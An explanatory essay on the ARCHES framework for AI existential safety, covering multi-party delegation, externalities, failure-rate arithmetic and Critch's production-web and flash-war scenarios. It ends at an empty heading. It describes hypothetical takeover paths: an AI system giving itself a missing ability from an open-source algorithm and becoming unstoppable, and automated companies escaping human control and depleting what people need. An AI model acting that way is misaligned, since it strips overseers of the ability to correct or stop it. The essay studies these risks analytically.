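# Many People Delegating to Many AI Systems as a Framing for AI Existential Safety

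## One person or many, one AI system or many

AI existential safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing human extinction, or something morally comparable to it. For most of its short history, the field pictured one very capable machine and the people trying to get it to do what they want. In its best-known thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a single superintelligent system whose task is to make paperclips. The system turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists any overseer who might cut production (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

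In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) thought this picture left out too much. They expected a world in which many people and institutions delegate work to many AI systems, and a catastrophe could result from the interactions among them without any one system being responsible. Research on making one system serve one person would then not be enough to keep humanity safe. Their critics answer that aligning single systems should still come first. The dispute depends on a few terms that people use loosely, so it helps to define them first.

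Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch lists an earlier doctorate in mathematics, work in algorithmic stock trading, and two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI. Krueger was at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and did graduate work there with Yoshua Bengio and two other deep learning researchers, according to Mila. Critch spent about two years on ARCHES, which examines how each of 29 areas of technical research could lower the risk of extinction and how each could backfire. It introduces the term "prepotent AI" for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop. According to its preface, ARCHES does not try to show that extinction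 is likely or to rank the 29 areas.

Critch and Krueger also review five earlier research agendas, from 2014 to 2018. They find that four do not directly address AI systems that serve more than one party. The fifth, a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and colleagues, comes closer in a section on law and ethics. None of the five discusses existential risk directly. The 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is typical. It covers accidents in machine learning, and its problems include systems that damage things their designers forgot to mention, game their own objectives, or meet conditions their training did not cover. All of these can arise with one machine and one designer. Critch and Krueger don't criticize the agenda for leaving out extinction, and they agree with Amodei and colleagues that people can usefully discuss accidents without extreme scenarios.

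### Four kinds of delegation

ARCHES treats the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which someone who wants something done hands responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. The principal (Critch and Krueger write "stakeholder") is the person or institution on whose behalf a system acts. Delegation comes in four kinds, depending on whether there is one principal or many, and one AI system or many. Buying groceries can illustrate all four.

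- Single/single: a family has a household assistant that watches the fridge and orders food.
- Single/multi: a grocery company, call it North, runs a fleet of agents. One forecasts demand, one sets prices, one plans the delivery vans.
- Multi/single: the residents of an apartment building buy in bulk through one system, and a committee of residents runs it. Some of them are vegans and some want cheap meat.
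- Multi/multi: North's agents bid for produce and warehouse space against the agents of a rival, South, while the family's assistant plays the two companies off against each other.

Each kind poses a different problem. The family needs to get the assistant to do what the family wants. North has one set of wishes to satisfy, but it has to divide the work among its agents and decide how freely each may act. The agents' decisions also have to fit together, since a price cut on strawberries does no good if the van planner has no room for them. The committee has one machine, but its members don't agree on what it is for. Critch had already worked on a similar case, discussed in an interview with Filan (2020), in which two people or organisations with different beliefs and preferences jointly build one agent. In the market where North meets South, nobody is in charge of the result. Critch and Krueger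 expect the first kind to give way to the last soon after the first works well, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis.

North is a company of thousands of people, but ARCHES allows it to be treated as one principal if it is organised well enough, and its members agree enough, that an AI system can model it as a single human. Critch and Krueger call the exact conditions for this an open research question. The question matters in practice because if North's directors disagree about what the pricing agent should aim at, single/multi delegation becomes multi/multi even though the number of AI systems hasn't changed.

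The number of systems is also a matter of judgement. Critch and Krueger count units as separate when each has fast, rich internal connections and only narrow channels to the others. By that test North's fleet is several systems, though an outside observer might prefer to call it one. They resist the single-system description because it hides the work of getting the parts to cooperate.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

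On their account, any kind of delegation requires three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, through means such as code, training data or typed requests. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when the first two have failed, such as by shutting the system down, repairing it or taking it apart.

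ARCHES explains comprehension, instruction and control with a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice has to know roughly what Bob can do and explain her wishes in a way he'll understand. She also needs to be able to revoke his computer access or fire him, because he may get something badly wrong even if he sincerely wants to carry out her wishes. Critch and Krueger separate control from instruction because pulling a machine's plug overrides every other channel, although it is in a sense also a way of telling the machine to stop. They add that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner who could pull the plug.

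All three are abilities of people, so the argument doesn't have to assume that an AI system is an "agent" with its own beliefs and desires. Defining them this way also keeps attention on the humans who are accountable for what they delegate.

Comprehension, instruction and control are easy to picture with one family and one assistant. The family reads the order before it goes out, tells the assistant about the peanut allergy, and can cancel the card. With more parties, each of these becomes a different problem. North may understand every agent in its fleet and still fail to foresee what the fleet does together. The residents' committee has to settle who may press the stop button. ARCHES leaves two answers open, since some systems might need every overseer's consent before they shut down, while others should let any single overseer shut them down. North also wants to understand South's pricing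 agent, which South regards as a trade secret. This raises the question, which the family doesn't face, of whether one party can inspect another's system without violating its privacy.

### Alignment, safety and existential safety

The most common name for the family's problem is alignment. The version that matters here is intent alignment, which alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in an interview with Filan (2021) as the AI "trying to do what you want it to do." An AI can meet this definition and still make mistakes. In Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner wants them counts as aligned even if the owner doesn't. Fixing such mistakes is mostly a separate problem. Christiano left such problems out of the definition because they seemed much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

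Other writers use "alignment" more broadly. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and ARCHES has a similar definition. A few months after ARCHES, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defined alignment more narrowly as getting a system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. The "try" version is intent alignment, and Critch calls the "succeed" version impact alignment. Critch considers steering AI technology as a whole towards human values a worthy aim, but says it is already called governance.

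Part of the reason for the narrow reading is that nobody quite knows what the broad one means once there are many principals. Several systems might count as aligned when each serves its own principal, or when their combined effect is good, which leaves open whom it must be good for. In a 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length, Critch imagined a world full of people and AI systems in which some of the people are quickly getting rich and others quickly getting poor. That world is aligned for only some of them. Critch thought the debate over whether to call it aligned was important, but pointed out that one can ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling it first. This is why ARCHES uses the term "delegation", which still makes sense when there are fifty parties.

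Safety, in Critch's usage, means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, and a self-driving car that stays on the road is a case of it. Existential safety is an extreme special case: preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least as morally significant as extinction. (ARCHES had kept to extinction alone, on the ground that people can more easily agree on what counts.)

Critch insists on keeping the three goals apart, partly so that people can say plainly what they work on. Around 2015, people who worried about extinction found it hard to say so in computer science departments and used "AI safety" as a polite substitute. By 2020 the euphemism had begun to produce absurd claims. Critch reported hearing many times that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety". This usage hurts both groups, because it excludes work on cars from AI safety and keeps people who work on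 extinction from naming their subject.

The more important reason is that progress on one goal need not be progress on another. Ordinary safety deals mostly with harm that happens at one place and time, like a crash. Many ways of wrecking the Earth would take years and involve many parties, none of whom does anything that looks like an accident, and the rules that prevent such harm are usually classed as ethics. Critch thinks existential safety draws on both safety and ethics. ARCHES concludes that today's safety techniques may or may not carry over to more powerful systems, and that one that doesn't could do damage by giving people false confidence. Fairness and accountability, which few people classify as safety, might turn out to matter for survival.

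Critch holds that alignment is "not trivially helpful to existential safety", and that people who use the two terms as synonyms will have trouble noticing how solving alignment could create problems for existential safety. One can accept the distinction without sharing that worry. Christiano defines alignment at least as narrowly as Critch does, but they disagree about how much of the danger is an alignment problem in that narrow sense.

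### Externalities and bargaining failures

A situation is multipolar when it contains several powerful actors and none dominates, and unipolar when one does. Two things can go wrong in a multipolar world even if every AI system does what its owner asked. The example of the grocers illustrates both.

Suppose North and South each leave delivery to an AI agent with the instruction to maximise profit. Each agent can send the vans out by day only, or by day and night. Night vans are expensive, but they win customers from a rival that delivers only by day. They also wake the people who live along the route, who have no say in the matter. With invented numbers for profit, and for what the noise costs the residents:

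| | South: day only | South: day and night |
|---|---|---|
| North: day only | North 3, South 3, residents 0 | North 1, South 4, residents −2 |
| North: day and night | North 4, South 1, residents −2 | North 2, South 2, residents −4 |

If South keeps to daytime, going out at night earns North 4 instead of 3. If South goes out at night, joining in earns North 2 instead of 1. Night vans are therefore the better choice for North whatever South does, and the same holds for South. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that all the parties like less than another they could have agreed on. A bare promise to stay off the roads at night wouldn't help, because each agent gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. They need a way to enforce the promise, such as an enforceable contract. One point of disagreement between Critch and Christiano's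 side is whether capable AI agents would find such a way on their owners' behalf.

The residents' lost sleep is an externality, a harm to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. It doesn't affect either company's profits, so neither agent has any reason to consider it. A familiar example, which *The Need for Better Terminology* takes from Critch's interview, is pollution. Drivers get the whole benefit of driving to work but share the exhaust with everyone else.

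The two faults often occur together, but fixing one doesn't fix the other. If the bottom right-hand cell is changed so that each company earns 3.5 when both run at night, there is no bargaining failure, since no other outcome is better for both companies, but the residents still lose 4. If one owner buys both companies, the market becomes unipolar. With the original numbers, that owner keeps the vans in at night, because a total of 6 is more than 4 or 5, and the street is quiet. With the changed numbers, the owner sends the vans out at night because that brings in 7.

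## The argument that aligning each system to its user is not enough

The grocers' night vans cost a street its sleep. Getting from there to human extinction takes a longer argument, which Critch and Krueger spread over several chapters of ARCHES. It has five steps:

1. AI technology could become powerful enough that nobody can stop it, and it needn't be superintelligent to get there.
2. Most of the ways in which unstoppable technology could change the Earth would kill everyone, unless people take care to prevent that.
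3. Once one person can delegate well to one powerful system, many people will soon be delegating to many such systems.
4. Many systems together can be dangerous in this way even if no single team built anything dangerous.
5. People might not work out how to manage this in time if they start only when it has arrived.

If all five hold, research on making one system serve one person leaves out something humanity needs to survive. Critch and Krueger still call the alignment of a single system the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent machines into society safely, and they expect the harder cases to go badly without it. But they claim that solutions for the harder cases will be needed soon afterwards.

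### Power without superintelligence

The first step depends on the definition of prepotent AI. AI is prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if people couldn't stop or reverse that change even if they all agreed it should stop. Being able to redirect the change doesn't count as stopping it.

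Earlier writers usually started from superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger preferred to ask which abilities, at a minimum, would make a machine dangerous, since it might not need to surpass humans in every field. They also didn't want to assume that the machine would behave roughly like a rational agent with goals of its own, as Bostrom's argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence seems to do.

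They suggest three abilities that could make a system prepotent without superintelligence. The first is copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond. A virus can kill an animal this way without being smarter than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system. The second is persuading whole nations to hand over control of their resources. Their precedent is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's words at a time of political turmoil. The third is doing science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together. This third ability is hardly easier to achieve than superintelligence, since a machine that had it would be most of the way there. So the claim that prepotence is easier to reach rests mainly on copying and persuasion.

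The definition also applies to a world with many AI systems. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whoever made them and whether or not they cooperate. A market full of ordinary programs could therefore be prepotent even if no single program in it is. A technology could also become prepotent after years of use, and they count the moment it does as its deployment.

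### Human fragility

The second step is meant to show that prepotent technology would probably be fatal by default, though it need not be. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Prepotent technology would change the Earth globally in ways people could not reverse. Any particular change might well be harmless to us, but human life depends on many conditions, and violating just one is enough to end it. In Critch and Krueger's words, "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, on which a human would almost certainly die.

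The argument relies heavily on this comparison, which can mislead because nobody picks an AI system at random. Companies build AI for customers who want to stay alive, and this alone rules out many designs. Critch and Krueger allow for this. Their thesis is about a system that people deploy without any effort to make it safe, and they say that the real risk depends on which systems people would actually build, which in turn depends on how hard everyone tries to make them safe. They leave open how much effort would be enough, and the research they cite points both ways. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually fail catastrophically. Studies of unusually reliable organisations, including air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without serious incident.

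I think the fragility argument establishes fairly securely, for anyone who grants prepotence, that survival would take deliberate effort by somebody. Critch and Krueger also ask why anyone would take the risk when they could build useful AI that isn't prepotent. A single careful developer could ask the same question and stop, but it is less clear who would do so when the dangerous thing has many makers.

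### From one system to many

Suppose North, the grocery company, builds an agent that can run a whole business better than any human manager. Critch and Krueger describe four ways in which this comes to involve more than a single principal and a single system.

- Outsiders seek control. The government, the suppliers and the neighbours all want a say in something that can affect them so much.
- The creators fall out. North's directors never settled what to do with such an agent, perhaps because they didn't expect to succeed, and now that the stakes are high they disagree.
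- The creators sell copies, because there is money in it.
- Rivals replicate it. South sees what is possible and builds an agent of its own.

Outside pressure and internal disputes can increase the number of principals a system has, and sales and imitation can increase the number of systems. The multiplicity thesis is that soon after people have methods for delegating effectively to one powerful system, others will likely have incentives to share control of it or copy it.

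This is a modest claim about incentives only. North could still refuse to sell, keep its agent secret, or use its lead to put South out of business. The rest of the argument requires the incentives to prevail over these alternatives, and to do so quickly compared with the time people need to prepare. The state of AI in late 2026 gives some idea of whether this will happen.

At least three companies are near the front in AI capability. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's index of overall capability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166 points, level with another Anthropic model. Less than three weeks later, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

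The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail these companies. They matter more for the thesis, because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of strangers have on their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Older releases such as Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) fall in the same range. The lag grows after release, because an open model doesn't improve until its successor arrives. Kimi's had reached 93 days by December 3.

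Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months. A British government institute puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, in an analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

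The longest estimated lag comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. I give the private benchmarks more weight because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing model could be longer than any of these estimates.

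Even so, ten months is not long, and the abilities that spread include some that matter for safety. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security patches that had not yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

People are also using many systems at once. Half of the developers in a survey that Mozilla reports combine open and closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 had open weights. (OpenRouter handles only a part of all AI use, and perhaps not a typical part.)

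There is also evidence on the other side. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so few places could train or run a great many powerful systems. The leading companies also mostly rent out their best models instead of handing over copies. A company that does this can still switch the model off for all of its millions of users, which it couldn't do if it sold them copies.

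None of these figures show whether creators come into conflict with each other, and there is little evidence here about outsiders seeking control. Mozilla mentions that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, which is at least an example of an outsider considering whether to use its power.

I think the thesis holds up well on copying and selling for the AI of 2026. Critch and Krueger expected good single/single delegation first and multiplicity soon afterwards, but many systems arrived before any of them could fully do the job. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, to see whether AI could replace the staff, the verdict was "not yet".

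The evidence is strongest for the period before anyone has a nearly prepotent system, and it is less clear whether such a system would spread in the same way. Its owner would have much stronger reasons to keep it private, and a government might seize it. A four-month lead leaves several powerful actors in place only if the leader cannot get far ahead of the others or shut them out in that time.

### A danger that no team built

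The fourth step, which connects multiplicity to catastrophe, is that a group of developers can together produce a prepotent and deadly technology that none of them made alone. Critch and Krueger call this uncoordinated development and list it first among the ways such a technology could reach the world. In every other case on their list, one team is responsible, and the cases differ in what that team failed to notice, prevent or care about.

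In one example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine learning projects online. The system isn't prepotent, because it lacks one key ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent, which by the fragility argument makes it likely to be deadly. Safety-testing either product before release might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from combining them, and no one had worked on making the combination safe.

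Some people in both groups might see this coming and continue anyway, because each group's own incentives favour it. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon even though their combined emissions endanger them all. They use "AI pollution" to mean algorithms and hardware that accumulate in public until someone, or something, can combine them to cause a disaster. They propose that trusted assessors track what is publicly available and what it could be combined to do.

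This example could be a failure of single/single alignment, because a system aligned with Group A might have asked before giving itself a new ability, or left the algorithm alone. A clearer example is when each system does exactly what its owner wants and the harm falls on others, like the noise of the night vans. An economy of automated companies that no longer need human workers or customers would be a much larger example of the same kind.

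In a later exchange with Christiano, Critch made the general point that giving everyone an aligned system amounts to "turning up the volume" on each person's power to act. Critch saw no reason why this should make society better able to survive, and thought it might only bring a destructive outcome sooner. On this view, a system also has to fit into society, so it must be transparent, and other people must be able to see for themselves that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people would fight over what it is doing and whom it favours. Critch thought the largest single source of existential risk from AI was problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. That is a personal estimate, and a reader who expects aligned systems to help their owners negotiate could reasonably put the risk from these problems much lower.

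### A million operations

Critch's November 2020 post on research areas also calculates how safe each operation involving AI must be when there are a great many of them. Critch lists six kinds of operation, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system in a new setting, or one AI system building another. Suppose a million such operations take place, and any one of them could go wrong in a way that ends humanity. How safe must each one be for us to be 55% sure that all of them are safe?

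If every operation has the same chance of being safe and failures are independent, the chance that all million are safe is the chance for one operation raised to the millionth power. For the overall chance to be 55%, each operation's chance must be the millionth root of 0.55, or about 99.99994%. That allows roughly one failure in 1.7 million operations. With even a 99.99% chance for each operation, the chance that all million are safe would be only about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

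A million may be far too low. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each of them carried out just one operation of this kind, the allowance would shrink to one failure in about 3.3 billion. (One item on Critch's list goes the other way. It is an hour in which AI has more control over the Earth than humans do, and a million of those take 114 years.)

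The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and this is doubtful. Many of the million operations would be the work of copies of the same model. If a flaw makes one copy fail, it may make the others fail too, and if one is sound then so are the rest. Take a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and suppose, to keep things simple, that all copies of a model succeed or fail together:

| Different models | Operations by each | Chance that all million are safe |
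|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 99.99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ |

The real world is between the extremes, since copies of a model have the same weights but are used in different situations. It is probably far from the bottom row, since only a handful of leading models are in use. Critch's figure is therefore much too strict as a requirement on the failure rate of each operation, if the worry is that a single failure could be fatal.

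For most of the operations on the list, though, the world would normally survive a single failure. Suppose instead that society can absorb up to 1,000 failures in a million operations. If each operation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, there would be about 100 failures, give or take 10 or 20, and a disaster would practically never happen. If every operation relies on the same model, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million fail together. So shared models make a disaster less likely when one failure is enough to cause it, but more likely when it takes many. Critch and Krueger touch on this elsewhere in ARCHES, where they suggest that a program running on many machines should consider what happens if all its copies make the same choice, much as a voter tempted to stay at home might wonder how many others on the same side are thinking the same thing.

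Critch's second calculation is about harm that accumulates. If a million operations must not cause more than 100 units of destruction in total, each may cause at most 0.0001 units on average. The post gives 0.00001, which is too small by a factor of ten. This calculation is still more robust than the first, because the average harm per operation determines the total whether or not failures are connected, and no single operation has to be fatal. It also fits the many-party argument, which is about harm to which everyone contributes a little.

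Neither calculation alone shows that single/single research is too narrow. The need for extremely reliable systems seems like a reason to do more of it, and only two of Critch's six kinds of operation involve one AI system affecting another. The calculations connect to the larger argument because nobody sees the whole million. A company that has watched its own system run safely 1,000 times can't rule out a failure rate of about three in a thousand, which is thousands of times too high by Critch's standard. Critch raises a version of this problem and adds that the setting will keep changing after the test.

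### Preparing without a forecast

The last step of the argument is about what would happen if good single/single delegation arrived while many-party delegation was still poorly understood. Critch and Krueger set out three views.

On the optimistic view, people would use ordinary institutions to keep powerful systems in check, so technical work in advance is not urgent. The main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the production of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. According to ARCHES, countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Another success is the internet's basic protocols, which came from a community with no formal hierarchy.

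On the pessimistic view, people would struggle. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas but lacked tactics suited to them, and the casualties were unprecedented. A more recent example is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which competing trading programs played a part. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people will be able to think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly. But if the fastest-growing industries were heavy polluters, they could wreck the environment before anyone responded, and some people would probably use the upheaval to grab power.

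Historical examples like these can't settle the matter, since anyone can find more on either side, but they do show that speed and the chance to learn from harm matter. On both, the Montreal Protocol is less reassuring than it first seems. Fourteen years was quick for a treaty, but in 2026 a new AI ability takes between two and ten months to go from the best public model to one that anybody can download. The treaty also responded to harm that people had time to observe and then reduce. Critch and Krueger point out that society usually corrects a premature release by learning from it, which it couldn't do after extinction.

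The third view, which they adopt, is precautionary. They decline to predict whether future institutions will cope, and say that this question misses the purpose of pessimism, since a pessimist's warning is most useful if it prevents what it warns of. They instead offer a value judgement, which they call multi/multi preparedness, that it is wise to think in technical detail about the problems that delegation by many parties to many systems could cause, and about possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them.

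A value judgement of this kind is hard to refute with optimism about institutions, because someone who thinks they will manage nine times out of ten can still want to prepare for the tenth. A better objection is that time researchers spend studying many-party delegation is time they don't spend aligning single systems. If most of the danger lies in single systems, they should spend that time there instead.

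ARCHES doesn't rank research areas, so it can leave this question open. In a later post, Critch does rank them, and is much less cautious. Critch says about half of the motivation for writing the post was a concern that progress on single/single alignment is "inadequate" for existential safety. Many alignment researchers see their work as a step towards solving the larger problem, and Critch agrees that it is a good first step. But most AI researchers had long described making systems more capable as a first step towards using them safely, and Critch thought they had been too slow to consider what would come next.

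## How many systems together could cause a catastrophe

In the Group A and Group B example, two teams together make something deadly without meaning to. The example is only a few sentences long and doesn't describe a society. Since 2020, Critch and others have written longer stories in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future, though no single person, company or machine is responsible. Most of these stories are about the economy.

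### An economy that can do without people

The earliest of these takes up about a page of ARCHES. Critch and Krueger start from the worry that AI will take people's jobs. An economy in which machines did most of the trading and consuming would be bleak, they write, but it wouldn't threaten anyone's survival. In their scenario, the threat to survival develops after idealists set up companies that run without human staff, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and these companies outcompete the ones that people run. Similar companies go into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually some combination of these companies can supply itself with everything it needs and keep growing without people.

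At that point people lose their bargaining power. A company has to treat human workers and customers tolerably because they can quit or shop elsewhere, but a company that buys from and sells to machines has no such reason. A town that wants a clean river has nothing to offer that company in return. Critch and Krueger think such an economy could be prepotent as a whole. Their fragility argument implies that its waste and resource use would then endanger people by default, unless the leading companies agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for people who produce nothing the companies want. Nobody would have been responsible for making this economy safe, because no particular person or group would have deployed it. To prevent this outcome, Critch and Krueger call for mechanisms that keep people, and AI systems aligned with people, economically relevant.

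### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, worked this sketch up into a full story called the production web. The first version goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly.
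2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the pressure to automate spreads to nearly every industry.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need no input from outside. One of them builds an assistant that can do software engineering, and within a few years most of these companies have no human workers left. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.
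4. The companies now make deals faster than banks can process them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
5. People enjoy a great wealth of cheap goods. Even the companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against them, because antitrust law looks at whether consumers are worse off.
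6. Everyone eventually realises that the companies are working towards something incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are everywhere, with strong defences, and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until people can't survive.

Nothing looks like a disaster for most of the story, and anyone who wanted to stop the process early on would struggle to identify a victim.

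In Critch's second version of the story, programmers lose their work before managers do. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies do and how it benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

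The fourth version is much faster. A company launches a digital currency and, to get people to use it, gives away software for building organisations that find and broker business deals by themselves. Five such organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Some run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to make deals. By day 150 the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. One organisation builds free houses, and homeowners who might object get free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so a single factory would lead to more than a thousand in four days if none ran out of materials.

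| Version | What AI takes over first | How banks and governments respond | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | Companies bypass the banks, and regulators lose track | Years |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | Same as above | Years |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Banks automate, and countries compete to loosen their rules | Years |
| Fast digital organisations | Deal-making between companies | Governments are slow to oppose something that looks beneficial | One to two years |

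In all four versions, automation increases, human control shrinks, and people die of the same shortages. Critch wrote all of them, so their similarity is not evidence that the real world would go the same way. They are useful because they show that the plot depends on one assumption, competitive pressure to produce. If faster production always wins, the outcome hardly depends on whose job goes first or what the banks do.

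### The flash war

In Critch's other main story, Countries A and B each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, if the systems detect an attack, they annihilate the enemy and its allies without human involvement. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, teams of people watch the systems' output, with public instructions to retaliate just as completely. Country A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information, and everyone dies in this version too.

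Human oversight doesn't help here because the people have only the machine's information and are under orders not to wait. This assumes both that they have such orders and that they would obey them. Unlike a machine with a fixed rule, a crew that distrusts its screen can hold back, so the second version is probably somewhat less dangerous than the story suggests.

More reliable detectors would make the flash war, which one could call an accident, less likely. But a false alarm is fatal only because both countries have promised to answer an attack with annihilation, distrust each other, and have no agreed way to calm things down. Critch suggests that these background conditions are what the researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural risk. A slower war would leave more time for peacemaking, though Critch thinks it could also end in extinction if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier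 robots.

### Processes that run whoever carries them out

Critch sees the same kind of process behind both stories and calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. A RAAP tends to run its course in a group whichever members carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because whoever is at the front chooses the way, and different people may be at the front at different times.

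Suppose you want to keep one of the walkers from going to that restaurant. Talking to her alone may fail because she wants to stay with her friends, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. Similarly, Critch believes that aligning or shutting down one system or one company wouldn't stop some dangerous processes involving AI, and might be harder than changing the structure in which all the companies operate.

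Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explains "agent-agnostic" in economic terms. The term describes cases where a market's structure, and roles such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

A process that recovers from disturbances probably has a control loop, like the one a thermostat provides in a heating system. In the production web, competition is that loop. If North, the grocery company, keeps its human managers while South automates, North's prices stay higher and it loses customers until it automates too or closes. Either way, shoppers end up buying from automated grocers. Critch warns against treating such a loop as an agent with its own aims.

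To illustrate the loop with invented numbers, suppose automated grocers have a tenth of the market and their sales grow by 50% a year relative to those of grocers with human managers. They will have half the market in between five and six years, and nine tenths in about eleven, whether North or South automates first. If the advantage is only 5% a year, they will need about 45 years to reach half. A smaller advantage slows the process a great deal, but the process stops only if the advantage is removed.

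One commenter, who has everyone they mentor on alignment study the post, faults Critch for assuming that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist. Either would shrink the advantage of automating, and if resistance grew as automation spread, the advantage could disappear while people still ran part of the market.

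Critch gives two explanations of how humanity would have died out in the production web. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible. The natural remedy is to give every agent a strong enough preference against human extinction and against pushing people aside. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to produce gradually removed people from control and then drove them to extinction. The remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other, and thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

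The second remedy is much vaguer than the first, and Critch concedes that someone still has to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry. Gilbert is more specific, arguing that such a failure would most likely come about through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

Not every RAAP is harmful. One harmful example is AI companies dropping their safety standards because any company that keeps them falls behind. But Critch also cites policy research showing that companies in an industry have sometimes competed to raise their standards. The routines that keep unusually reliable organisations running safely are also RAAPs.

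### Harm without a responsible party

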